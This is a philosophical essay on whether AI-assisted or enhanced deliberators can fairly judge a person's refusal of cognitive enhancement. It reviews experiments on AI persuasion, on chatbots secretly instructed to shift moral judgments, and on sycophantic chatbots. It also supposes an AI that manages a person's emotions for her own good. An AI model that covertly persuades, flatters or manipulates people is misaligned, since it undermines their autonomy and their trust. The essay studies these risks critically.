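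A language model then scored each discussion for quality of reasons, respect for other views and efforts to find agreement. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups, so about 62% of them scored above the median video group. They scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the groups that had written alone. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start.

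The chatbot also led people to reconsider sooner. Before the discussion, 30.1% of its users changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23.0% of the writers and 17.4% of the video watchers. By the end, ratings in all three conditions had moved in the same direction and by nearly the same average amount, between 0.73 and 0.79 points on a seven-point scale. Li and colleagues infer that the chatbot did not systematically steer people. This is reassuring, but the study tested only a chatbot designed to be neutral, in a half-hour session.

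Writing alone left people with more extreme positions than watching the video did. The effect was small (0.14 standard deviations), but it suggests that a year in the library could harden Ruth's refusal if she spent it collecting reasons for her original view.

AI systems can also join a group as ordinary members rather than as mediators. In the experiment reported in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), such agents made many small adjustments that changed the conventions groups settled on. The paper recommends keeping the agents few where people are supposed to set their own norms, because a small number can speed up agreement without redirecting it. An outsider might be unable to distinguish a consensus changed by AI agents from one that people had reached by themselves. In a long reflection full of AI representatives, living people could easily be the minority.

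### How far AI moves people, and for how long

An AI used to persuade has much larger effects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the kind of persuader.

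The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. People were also poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that the other party had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims in the conversation.

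Ruth's refusal is probably harder to shift than an opinion about policy. The debaters had picked policies they expected to argue well, and a participant who changed her mind did not have to act on it. The fourth experiment did involve a small cost. People could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, and the AI raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus, compared with 6.6% for professional canvassers.

Most of the influence wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 people from the first three experiments again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which reports earlier UK experiments, found that 36% to 42% of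 the immediate effect remained after one month. Both results are consistent with a gradual decline, though they come from different models and people.

Moral judgments may behave differently. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. The participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and others with a neutral chatbot. When the first chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from about 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing.

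The sample was small, and only 26 people contributed to the result for strictness. Ordinary drift might also explain the changes in ratings. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle of the scale when people answer a second time, and the chatbot pushed ratings in that direction unless they were already at the midpoint. The ratings in the control condition had started near the middle, so they had less room to drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. If they are right, a short conversation can change how bad an act seems to someone for at least two weeks, without the person noticing the attempt. Ruth's attachment to ordinary limits is also an evaluation, so a conversation might change it in the same way.

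### When the help goes away

DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, proposes a standard close to the removal test. Its paper *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* borrows David Krakauer's distinction between tools that strengthen an ability and tools that replace it. An abacus strengthens an ability, because people who train with one can still do arithmetic after they put it away. A tool replaces an ability if the ability declines once the tool is gone. By this standard, DemocracyNext objects to platforms that simulate a public and ask it what citizens would think, because no citizen learns anything or becomes better at deliberating.

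*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people, some of whom had an AI assistant for a series of problems and then lost it without warning. In the first experiment, people who had used the AI on twelve fraction problems solved 57% of the next three on their own, while people who had worked unaided throughout solved 74%. But participants who could not do fractions were more likely to stay in the AI group, because the AI could get them through the screening.

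The second experiment corrected this by testing everyone beforehand. Among the 585 people in the analysis, those who had used the AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for those who had not. This gap is a better estimate of the effect than the first experiment's, and much smaller. AI users who said they had mostly asked for answers did worst, at 65%, whereas those who had asked for hints scored 76%, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the comparison does not prove that asking for hints protects people.

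The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, which is too short for anyone to lose a skill in the ordinary sense. More likely, the unaided group had practiced more, and some people who were used to instant answers stopped trying. Thinking about one's values may also need practice. If Ruth asked her assistant every evening what her reasons amounted to, she might become less able to work that out herself, although results from fraction problems are weak evidence for this.

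Chatbots that ask questions instead of answering them seem a natural remedy, but de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, warns that people may come to reflect only when the system prompts them, and would then stop reflecting if they lost the tool. He also notes that researchers have mostly tested such prompts in single sessions. For example, nobody knows what a year of daily use would do in the case of the seven-minute chatbot that improved group discussions.

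### Meeting a machine's account of one's values

An AI representative would need a picture of what Ruth cares about, and that picture might change her. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people exchange messages with a chatbot for a month. In two-hour interviews, they then showed the participants what an AI had inferred about them: a map of the topics they had discussed, answers to dilemmas written in their own voice, and a chart of their values beside one based on a standard questionnaire. Thirteen of the 20 left convinced that AI can understand human values.

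The AI's chart matched the questionnaire moderately well, with a correlation of about 0.58, but it tended to overestimate how much people valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition. An AI that made the same errors with Ruth might describe her as an independent person who would enjoy greater powers, and understate her attachment to the ordinary human condition.

*AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026), a second account of the study, reports that five of the 20 participants preferred the AI's chart to their own. One realised she had misread some survey questions, which looks like a real correction. Another thought her own answers reflected a Korean habit of choosing the middle of a scale. Others found the AI's written reasoning so persuasive that they immediately revised their view of themselves,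 and several noticed they were deferring to it as they did so. With 20 participants and no later interview, the study cannot show how many of these revisions were improvements or how long they lasted.

Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues designed CONSIDER, the prototype described in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026), for issues such as abortion and war, on which people with coherent but incompatible values may never agree. One AI agent asks the user what she believes, why, and how strongly, and writes a summary for her to correct. Another constructs an opponent with stable values of its own, to keep the AI from softening the opposing view to please her. The opponent then argues with her and tries to identify which of their disagreements are about facts and which are about values. Finally, she receives an analysis of the conversation. The aim is for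 her to understand her own position better, whether or not she changes it.

That would suit Ruth. A capable advocate of implants could show her that her fear of surgery rests on a factual mistake and that her attachment to limits does not. But nobody has measured whether CONSIDER achieves its aim. Sixteen experts tried it in February 2026 and helped to identify its risks. Users might treat the exchange as a contest, or become more entrenched because they feel attacked. They might also let the AI form their beliefs for them, especially when it summarises their position. If the summary called Ruth's attachment to limits "discomfort with change", and she accepted the phrase because it was nearly right, she would then defend a weaker position than her own.

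### Would a refuser change her mind?

None of these experiments measured whether people who had refused an enhancement came to accept it after deliberating with AI. Most participants judged public policies or other people's conduct, or worked on exercises with fixed answers, and they did not have to live with the result as Ruth would.

Citizens' panels on genome editing or brain implants would be closer to the subject, but any change of opinion would concern what other people may do. DemocracyNext counts more than 1,000 assemblies and juries worldwide in which randomly selected people weigh evidence and make shared recommendations, and it cites research finding that such processes reduce polarisation and increase tolerance of other views. A panel might become more favourable to implants and recommend that they be legal, while every member still declined to have one.

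Existing findings suggest what to expect for each of Ruth's reasons. Her belief about danger is the easiest to change, since AI systems are good at supplying information and at getting groups to share it, but false claims about safety might change it just as well. If her attachment to limits weakened after a conversation, it would be hard to assume that she had learned something, because the chatbot in the Hong Kong study moved people in whichever direction its instructions required.

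Ruth's wish for a shared life could change even if the AI never mentioned implants. In a three-week study with 1,364 participants, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots in conversations about personal concerns. People normally preferred to take such concerns to friends and family. That preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the flattering chatbot than among users of the neutral one, largely because they felt understood. The effect is small, but Ruth fears a change in the same direction from the implant.

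To study this directly, researchers would have to recruit people who had refused a specific enhancement and record their reasons separately. They could randomly assign participants to receive either AI help or the same information without AI. They would need to ask participants again most of a year later, because answers given on the day could largely reflect a temporary influence.

### The findings under the five tests

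By the removal test, the AI in the fraction experiments did its users' work without enhancing them, since they were slightly worse off once it was removed. The reflective chatbot did better. Its benefit carried over into a discussion it took no part in, so it changed the people who used it, if only for half an hour.

Few participants could have integrated the help as Carter requires, because they had no time to learn when it was reliable. The charity experiments suggest that their feelings would have been a poor guide, since they trusted the process more when it was steering them. Long use might teach Ruth when to doubt her assistant, or it might just make her stop checking.

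The facilitator in the hiring task passes the comprehension test because the reasons came from the group's own members. A persuasive AI is harder to classify. Ruth could understand all 37 of its claims, and she could check them over a free weekend. A 14-minute conversation is too short to do either thoroughly, so she would fail to follow the case because she lacked time, not intelligence.

The evidence on value change is mixed. The neutral chatbot affected when people changed their minds but not the overall amount of change, while the chatbot with secret instructions shifted moral judgments in both directions. The same kind of help can therefore pass or fail this test depending on what designers tell the chatbot to do.

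Most of Ruth's reasons for refusing the implant do not count against talking to a chatbot, which involves no surgery and which most people can use. Some would count against a chatbot that flattered her and drew her away from her sister. She might also consent to a chatbot's questions and summaries but not to persuasion, and she would have to decide that separately from refusing the implant.

The implant would give Ruth lasting abilities, whereas AI help of this kind leaves her abilities much the same or slightly weaker. But that help could still determine whether she gets the implant. Suppose a scheme recorded her answer at the end of a conversation with a persuasive AI, and surgeons acted on it the following week. If the AI's influence faded as it did in the UK experiments, Ruth could regain her old attachment to ordinary limits within ten months, when she would already have the implant.

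## Does an enhanced judge settle the question in advance?

If a conversation with a chatbot weakened Ruth's attachment to ordinary limits, the attachment might recover, but enhancement might remove it for good. If a scheme then relies on the enhanced Ruth to judge whether the refusal should stand, a critic can argue that choosing her as the judge settled the answer in advance.

### The argument in steps

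The critic's argument goes as follows:

1. The scheme treats the assisted deliberator's verdict as the standard for whether Ruth's refusal should stand.
2. The assistance enhances the deliberator.
3. An enhanced deliberator cannot weigh the refusal as Ruth, the refuser, does.
4. So the scheme has fixed the verdict before anyone consults the deliberator.

Premise 1 is true of only some schemes. It fits Christiano's 2012 proposal exactly, because the modelled person's final output defines the AI's goal, and nothing else could show that output to be wrong. It fits CEV less well. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who goes by crazy88 point out that a philosophical definition of what is good for a person has to be right in every case, while extrapolating her volition is only a way for an AI to find out, accurately enough, what is good for her. On their reading,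 the verdict is evidence about Ruth's refusal and could be misleading.

Whether premise 2 is true depends on the kind of help and on whose definition of enhancement one accepts. To consider the argument in its strongest form, suppose the deliberator is a Ruth with extra neurons, who remembers and reasons far better than any unaided human.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, and even if that premise is true, the conclusion does not quite follow. A judge who cannot weigh the refusal as Ruth does might still uphold it for different reasons. The critic has to add that the difference between the judge and Ruth always leads the judge to favour the implant. This is plausible as a tendency, since people seldom wish away abilities they use every day, but a tendency does not settle the verdict in advance.

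Someone who makes this argument could mean any of three things. The authority charge is that the scheme assumes greater capacities entitle the enhanced Ruth to speak for the actual one. The value-change charge is that enhancement alters the values on which the refusal rested, so the judge decides without them. The evidence charge is that the verdict is weak evidence about whether the refusal is a mistake, because the judge would probably have recommended the implant even if the refusal were correct.

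Each charge can hold without the others. If the enhanced Ruth kept all her values and upheld the refusal, the actual Ruth could still object that nobody had asked her to appoint a judge. If she had signed a document last year appointing her enhanced self, the authority charge would no longer apply, but the enhancement might still remove her attachment to limits. And even a judge whom Ruth had appointed and who shared all her values might be so unreliable on this subject that her verdict was worth very little.

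Only the strongest form of the value-change charge would show that the scheme had fixed the answer in advance. It has the same structure as a mistake that philosophers identified in the 1970s in work unrelated to AI.

### The conditional fallacy

Shope (1978), in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, described a mistake he found in several theories of knowledge, in John Rawls's definition of "good", and in some versions of the theory that morality depends on what an ideal observer would approve. These theories explain what is true of someone by what would be true under some other condition. Southwood (2012), in *Deliberative Contractualism and the Conditional Fallacy*, says roughly that such a theory commits the fallacy when it gives the wrong answer about the real circumstances because the imagined ones differ from them.

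A man who wants to go to the cinema has a reason to look up when the film starts. A fully informed version of him would not look it up, because he would already know. So if a person has reason to do only what he would want to do if fully informed, this man has no reason to check the time, which is absurd. Robert Johnson raised a similar objection in 1999 against theories that tie a person's reasons to the motives of a better version of himself. Sušnik, who defends such a theory, states the difficulty: someone may have a reason entirely because he is not ideally placed, and his better self might not be inclined to act on it.

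*Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy* (Robertson 2003) gives a more extreme case. Emma has a brain condition that makes her unable to reason soundly about anything. A pill would cure her, but it causes extreme and eternal pain in anyone who can already reason soundly, even about a single matter. Emma seems to have an excellent reason to take the pill, but if she could reason soundly, she would have an excellent reason not to.

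Suppose a scheme asks the enhanced Ruth whether she wants the implant for herself. She says no, because she already has the memory and reasoning it would provide. Taken at face value, her answer upholds the refusal, but for a reason unrelated to Ruth's. If the scheme instead asked whether she would like to return to ordinary limits, she would probably say no again, but giving up abilities one relies on is different from never acquiring them. Neither answer addresses Ruth's choice, which is whether to leave a life within those limits, because her enhanced self no longer has such a life to leave. The fallacy therefore does not always favour enhancement. Whether the answer favours the implant depends on how the designers phrased the question.

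Sobel (2001), in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, calls a reason fragile if a person has it but would lose it by becoming ideally informed. He imagines a distinctive taste that people are glad to have tried once but never want again, so they have a reason to try it only until they have done so. Ruth's fragile reason is instead a reason to avoid an experience. She wants to live her whole life within ordinary limits, which would no longer be possible once she had gone beyond them, even if surgeons later removed the device.

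Sobel suspects that fragile reasons are common, and he thinks they are perfectly good reasons. If he is right, an enhanced Ruth who feels no pull towards ordinary limits has not shown that Ruth was wrong to feel one, because the pull would have disappeared whether or not it gave Ruth a good reason.

Ruth's wish for a shared life could disappear in the same way. An enhanced Ruth who drifted away from her sister years ago would no longer have that closeness to protect. Her fear of surgery is different, because she would lose it by learning that it is unfounded.

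A defender of the scheme might answer that the enhanced Ruth lost her attachment by thinking better, which is how people ought to lose attachments. In another of Sobel's examples, a woman has no interest in counting blades of grass and would acquire one only through radical brain surgery. The philosopher Bernard Williams holds that a person has a reason only if she could reach it by sound deliberation from the motives she already has, so the possibility of surgery gives this woman no reason to count grass. The defender regards extra neurons as an aid to sound deliberation, while Ruth regards them as surgery that could change what she cares about. They may be both, in which case the enhanced Ruth's lack of interest in limits doesn't show whether better deliberation or altered motives produced it.

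### Asking for advice instead

Railton's account of Lonnie and his milk already addressed the problem with asking what an improved self wants, because Lonnie-Plus gives advice for someone in Lonnie's place. Rosati (1995) called the improved self in such theories an ideal advisor. She and Sobel both criticise these theories, but they agree that asking for the improved self's advice is better than asking what it wants.

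The repair easily handles the simpler cases. A fully informed person with a refined palate may choose an expensive wine for herself but tell her ordinary self, who can't taste the difference, to buy the cheap one. The Emma who can reason soundly would refuse the pill for herself but tell the actual Emma to take it at once.

Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, discusses a squash player who has just lost badly and is furious. A fully rational version of her would walk over and shake her opponent's hand. If the actual player went near her opponent, she would smash the woman in the face with her racquet, so a good advisor tells her to leave the court and calm down.

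The advisor therefore has to accept some facts about the person she advises and correct others. Tubert draws the line between motivated desires, which depend on other desires through reasoning, and unmotivated ones, which do not. Someone who wants to catch the number 5 bus because she thinks it goes to the beach should stop wanting to if it goes somewhere else. Her desire to be at the beach does not depend on another desire in this way, so the advisor has to accept it.

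The distinction sorts Ruth's reasons fairly well. Her desire to avoid surgery is motivated by a desire to stay healthy and a false belief about the risks, so the advisor will disregard it once she has seen the trial results. Ruth's attachment to ordinary limits seems unmotivated, and if so, the advisor has to take it into account. Her wish to share her life with her husband, sister and friends is also unmotivated. But Ruth refuses the implant for their sake only because she believes it would separate her from them, and the advisor can check that belief.

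An enhanced advisor could therefore tell Ruth, "The operation is safe, and I would hate to lose my own powers, but you should keep refusing." In the same way, a woman who left her village at eighteen and would never move back can tell a cousin who loves the place to stay. She can see that the cousin's love of the village is a reason to stay, even though she does not share it.

An enhanced judge therefore need not rule against the refusal. Premise 3 may still be true in the sense that the advisor does not feel what Ruth feels, but the advisor can give that feeling weight without sharing it, and could rule for or against the refusal.

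The result depends on which question the scheme puts to her. An ideal advisor has to say what Ruth should do, given what Ruth cares about. CEV's formula refers to what people would wish if they were smarter and better informed, which could be read as asking what the extrapolated people want for themselves. The result also depends on who decides which of Ruth's desires are basic. An advocate of the implant could argue that she values limits only because she thinks they keep her humble and close to other people. If that were so, her attachment would be motivated rather than basic, and evidence that implant users stay humble and close to their families would undermine it. Someone could test this without enhancing anyone, by asking Ruth whether she would still want to keep her limits if she were certain of staying humble and close to others without them. If she said yes, the advocate would need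 to do more than show that limits have uses.

In a 1997 article, Johnson objected that the repair connects a person's reasons with advice but no longer with anything that moves anyone. The enhanced Ruth might want the actual Ruth to have an implant, though neither wants one herself. Tubert replies that the connection to motivation survives as long as the advisor works from desires the person already has and recommends only what that person could recognise as a reason and act on. She quotes Williams's remark that "I cannot" puts a stop to advice.

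Suppose the enhanced Ruth's case for the implant rests on considerations that no unenhanced person could follow, however long the explanation. On Tubert's account, the enhanced Ruth could not properly offer that case as advice, and Ruth would have no reason to act on it. Philip Pettit and Michael Smith disagree. They think a person can have a reason she is unable to recognise, provided that a fully rational version of her would want her to act accordingly. A defender of the enhanced judge will probably side with them, since the point of consulting someone cleverer is that she may notice things Ruth can't. But the enhanced Ruth might be able to explain many of those things to Ruth, and the disagreement affects only the ones she could not explain.

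Railton's wording also creates a problem, because it refers to what the advisor would want a person to want. Sobel notes that an advisor might want someone to have a desire only because of its side effects. The enhanced Ruth might conclude that Ruth should keep refusing, and might want her to stay frightened of surgery because fear would help her resist pressure from her colleagues. An AI that acted on this would be managing Ruth's emotions for her own good. Sobel suggests asking instead what kind of life the advisor would want her to have, which gives the AI less reason to manipulate her.

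### Could she value an ordinary life?

An advisor told to respect Ruth's values may still be bad at judging her life. In 1994, Sobel argued that someone who had grown used to perfection might think her ordinary self so limited that she would be better off dead. People who imagine living with severe brain damage sometimes react this way because they compare that life with their current one. The advisor would also be comparing lives rather than measuring how well the ordinary life goes for the person living it.

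Even an advisor who didn't wish Ruth dead might regard Ruth's memory as Ruth would regard dementia. Most people would treat a patient's dementia if they could, even if he had become attached to being forgetful, and an advisor who saw Ruth this way would give little weight to her attachment to her memory. The value-change charge then becomes the weaker claim that the advisor's verdict leans towards the implant.

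*Against utilitarianism*, a critical reconstruction of Sobel's 1994 paper, dismisses this worry as anthropomorphic, since an ideal judge need not be capable of contempt. That reply is fair if the judge can be any well-designed system. But the enhanced Ruth is supposed to speak for Ruth because she *is* Ruth, so the designers cannot remove her human reactions without weakening that claim. Removing them might also take away what allows her to understand Ruth. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's view that the limitations that idealisation removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do. It is hard to say how much of Ruth's attachment a mind without those limitations could grasp.

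A more promising reply is to correct the comparison. In experiments, people typically feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as a gain of the same size. An advisor who imagines moving down to Ruth's level would therefore feel the difference far more strongly than Ruth would if she moved up. Designers could have the advisor assess each life as a whole, without treating her own as the starting point, and give her an accurate model of how Ruth experiences her days. The advisor would then know that Ruth enjoys dinner with her husband and does not miss a memory she never had. This should remove most of the contempt, though the advisor would still have to decide how much an attachment to limits is worth in a life that is going well.

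Muehlhauser and crazy88 tried another approach, inspired by Bostrom's work, in which several versions of a person form a parliament. These versions start from different times and develop along different paths, then vote and bargain over what to recommend. This helps with another of Sobel's objections, that a person has many possible ideal selves who may give conflicting advice. But they concede that the worry about contempt may still apply to a parliament. Fifty enhanced versions of Ruth could disagree about many things and still all look back on ordinary memory as a disability.

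Sobel also argued that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can prevent a person from judging another fairly. In the best method he could find, the advisor lives each life in turn with her memories of the others blocked, then recovers all the memories at the end. Ruth's advisor would spend forty years within ordinary limits and forty with an implant, and then remember both. Sobel objected that suddenly recalling a life is very different from living it, and that the process might drive her mad. Ruth's advisor would also probably need a memory much better than a human one to keep eighty years of experience vivid enough to compare. An enhanced person would then make the final comparison, remembering ordinary limits but no longer living within them.

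This objection sets a high standard for the advisor, perhaps higher than anyone sets for ordinary judges. People choose careers and cities without having lived every alternative, and many of them choose well. *Against utilitarianism* rejects the assumption that a judge of lives must never make mistakes. One commenter on it added that if some well-informed versions of a person prefer one life and some prefer another, the two lives may not be comparable. If neither life is better for Ruth, her refusal is not a mistake. Occasional errors therefore don't disqualify an enhanced advisor, but it matters a great deal whether they are mostly in the same direction.

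### Does Ruth have to listen?

Rosati made two objections to the ideal advisor, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review of her article. The first is that what is good for a person has to connect with what she cares about, and she may not care what her advisor wants for her. For example, someone who freely points out her friends' faults may have no empathy, but her advisor needs empathy to understand how her criticism feels to her friends. She may therefore be unmoved by what the advisor wants for her.

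Rosati also objects that the advisor may have no standpoint from which to choose. Fully appreciating a life of sympathetic attention to others takes a different personality from fully appreciating a life of resolute insensitivity. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to change so completely between them that no stable personality would remain to prefer either. Similarly, an advisor who could fully appreciate both Ruth's love of limits and the pleasures of going beyond them might have no settled view about which mattered more.

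Norlin thinks Rosati has shown that this advisor is hard to imagine, but not that it is impossible. He also observes that her arguments apply only to an advisor who knows everything about the person's options. They would not apply to an advisor who knew only as much as the person herself was capable of knowing, and Rosati might accept such an account. Robertson likewise asks why an ideal advisor has to be fully informed when it might be enough to know what is relevant to the decision.

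This would be a large concession for Ruth. An advisor who knows only what Ruth could learn does not need extra neurons, and Ruth could in principle become that advisor by studying long enough. But the advisor would miss any reason that only an enhanced mind could discover, and those reasons are why someone might want an enhanced judge.

Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati without limiting the advisor's knowledge. Rosati argued that people hold ideals about what kind of person to be, which can conflict with their current motives, and that full-information theories leave these ideals out. Beaulieu counts them among a person's motives. Ruth's advisor would then start with her ideal of living within ordinary limits. This helps ensure that the advisor considers the ideal fairly, but the advisor could still give it up after learning more.

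Rosati later proposed a test that comes closer to the authority charge, based on a view she calls two-tier internalism. The test depends on what Ruth would care about in the best conditions for reflection that people can normally attain, when she is rested, calm, and aware of the available facts. If she would then care that some improved version of her wanted a thing for her, that version is a suitable judge of whether the thing is good for her. Otherwise, the improved version's wishes do not settle what is good for her.

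Ruth would probably want to know what a better-informed self thought about the risk of infection. On the value of ordinary limits, though, she might reply that she has chosen not to become the enhanced Ruth, and that the enhanced Ruth's view has no special authority over her.

Sobel thinks this gives the person too much control. He believes a person's reasons depend on what she cares about, but he does not think the standards for sound deliberation do. Even if all rational people wanted to look at great art, he points out, it would not follow that sound deliberation means thinking in front of a Rembrandt. Nor can someone make geography irrelevant to his holiday plans by not caring what geographers think. By the same reasoning, Ruth's dislike of enhancement is not evidence that enhanced people think badly.

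In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) discusses why anyone should defer to idealised judgment, in reply to the philosopher David Enoch. Enoch gives the example of checking a watch's battery, which makes sense because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be correct and changing the battery would be pointless. Enoch argues that people who think a person's desires determine what is good for her have no similar reason to improve those desires before consulting them.

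Sobel answers that idealising gives the person an accurate understanding of what her options would be like. Someone comparing flavours of ice cream might clean her palate before each sample, because the taste of toothpaste, for example, would give her a false impression of the first one. She only wants to respond to the ice cream as it is, not to reach an answer that somebody else has already decided is correct.

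This rationale supports a good deal of assistance, but much less enhancement. Cleaning the taster's palate gives her a truer impression of each flavour, while replacing her taste buds would give her a true impression of how the flavours taste to someone else. But Ruth's surgeons are, in effect, offering her new taste buds. An enhanced Ruth therefore knows things about life with an implant that Ruth cannot easily learn in any other way, and Ruth should listen to her about them. The rationale gives the enhanced Ruth no greater authority than Ruth on the value of a life within limits, since Ruth already knows what such a life is like.

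So the authority charge still partly holds. Ruth may have to accept the enhanced Ruth as an expert on the implant, but that does not commit her to letting the enhanced Ruth decide the question.

### How much should the verdict move anyone?

Enoch's watch example also limits where the evidence charge applies. If a scheme defines a mistaken refusal as one the enhanced judge overturns, as a strict reading of premise 1 implies, she can never overturn a sound refusal, and it makes no sense to ask how reliable she is. Anyone who accepts this definition has to defend it against the authority charge. But if her verdict is evidence, its value depends on how often she would recommend the implant when a refusal was mistaken and how often when it was sound.

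The following numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured either rate. Suppose that, before consulting her, we think a refusal is as likely to be mistaken as sound. Suppose also that she recommends enhancement in 95% of the cases where the refusal is mistaken. Out of 200 refusals, 100 are mistaken, and she overturns 95 of those. If she also overturns 20 of the 100 sound refusals, she recommends enhancement 115 times in all. The chance that a refusal she overturns really was mistaken is

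95 / (95 + 20) ≈ 83%.

If she overturns 90 of the sound refusals, the chance is

95 / (95 + 90) ≈ 51%.

Her recommendation in the second case barely changes our starting probability of 50%. The table adds a case between these two and shows what to conclude when she upholds a refusal.

| Sound refusals she overturns | Chance of a mistake if she recommends enhancement | Chance of a mistake if she upholds the refusal |
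|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 6% |
| 50% | 66% | 9% |
| 90% | 51% | 33% |

She detects 95% of mistaken refusals in every row, so designers who tested her only on people like Fred, who is wrong about his boxes, would think her excellent even if her verdicts were almost worthless. They would also have to test her on people who were right to refuse.

The last column shows that even a heavily biased judge can be informative. If she overturns 90% of sound refusals but upholds Ruth's, the chance that Ruth is mistaken falls from 50% to 33%. Advice that goes against the advisor's usual leaning deserves attention, as when a car salesman tells a customer to keep her old car. But a judge with this bias would uphold only 15 of the 200 refusals, so Ruth would be unlikely to receive such advice.

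Consulting more enhanced Ruths would not help much. If ten judges from the bottom row made their errors independently and all recommended the implant, the chance of a mistake would rise to about 63%. In practice, whatever led one enhanced Ruth to overturn sound refusals would probably affect the others too, so the tenth recommendation would add very little to the first.

The starting estimate also matters. Someone who initially gave Ruth a 20% chance of being mistaken would raise that to 54% after a recommendation from the judge in the top row, but only to 21% after one from the judge in the bottom row.

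To know which row applies, designers would need examples of refusals that were sound by a standard other than the enhanced judge's opinion. They could find such examples for refusals based on danger. They could show the deliberator the early evidence about devices that later injured people and check whether she upheld patients' decisions to refuse them. She would probably do well, and extra intelligence might improve her results, so her verdict on Ruth's fear of surgery could be strong evidence. The other two charges have little force against that verdict, because Ruth already accepts correction on medical facts and her desire to stay healthy would survive the enhancement. But Ruth could reach the same conclusion without enhancement if she had the trial results, so the enhanced judge may not be needed.

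There is no comparable set of cases for Ruth's attachment to ordinary limits, because she and the designers would disagree about which earlier refusals were sound, and that is the disagreement they are trying to settle. They also could not assume that the enhanced Ruth would judge fairly. If she has lost the attachment and the scheme asks what she wants for herself, she will probably favour enhanced life whether or not Ruth's refusal is sound, which puts her near the bottom row of the table. Asking her to advise Ruth, with Ruth's basic desires held fixed, should move her up the table, but nobody can say how far. All three charges therefore hold against a scheme that only asks the enhanced Ruth what she prefers. Against a well-instructed advisor, the value-change charge is reduced to a suspicion of bias, but the authority and evidence charges remain. These charges do not show that Ruth's present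 judgment is more reliable, because unassisted judges have biases too.

The wish for a shared life involves both a prediction and a value judgment, and designers can test only the prediction. The enhanced Ruth could predict how often people with implants grow apart from their families, and researchers could compare her predictions with what happens to real families. If the predictions proved accurate, Ruth would have good reason to believe the enhanced Ruth about what would probably happen with her sister. She would have much less reason to defer to the enhanced Ruth on how much closeness to give up for a better memory, particularly if the enhanced Ruth had already given it up.

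## Is there a neutral level of assistance from which to judge?

A defender of the enhanced judge can make the same charge of prejudgment against the unenhanced one. If the enhanced Ruth favours the implant because she is used to having one, the actual Ruth may reject it because she is used to living without one. A scheme that consulted her without assistance would be no more neutral, because it would be biased towards refusal.

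### The reversal test

Experiments give the defender some support. When researchers asked electricity customers in California to choose among six combinations of price and reliability, most chose the one they already had. Of those with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it, and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Of those other customers, 58.3% chose to keep what they had, and 5.8% chose the reliable service.

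Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, cite this result as evidence of status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. They do not count every preference for the status quo as a bias. In another experiment, students received a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and about 90% declined to swap. Bostrom and Ord allow that the students may have grown fond of their mugs, which would not be a mistake. Ruth, too, may be biased towards the memory she has, or she may be fond of the life she leads with it.

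The reversal test is meant to expose the bias:

1. Take a proposal to change some quantity, such as human intelligence, that a critic expects to have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask the critic whether a change in the opposite direction would be good.
3. If she thinks that would be bad too, she is treating the present level as a local optimum, better than the levels just above and below it.
4. Ask her why. Few of the possible levels are local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were.
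5. If she has no good explanation, suspect status quo bias.

Ruth would refuse a drug that dulled her memory, so she needs to explain why she would also refuse an enhancement. Bostrom and Ord consider four explanations and reject them all in the case of intelligence. The first is that evolution has already found the best level. But evolution favoured reproduction rather than happiness, and it worked at a time when a bigger brain was hard to feed and made birth more difficult. The second is that adjusting would be difficult, but she would only have to adjust once, and the benefits would last. The third is that the outcome is uncertain, but it might be better than anyone expects. A tribe of Australopithecus, early relatives of humans, could not have foreseen literature or humour when deciding whether to acquire modern intelligence. The fourth is that a radically enhanced Ruth would be a different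 person, which might be bad for the Ruth who exists now. Bostrom and Ord take this worry more seriously when the enhancement is very large.

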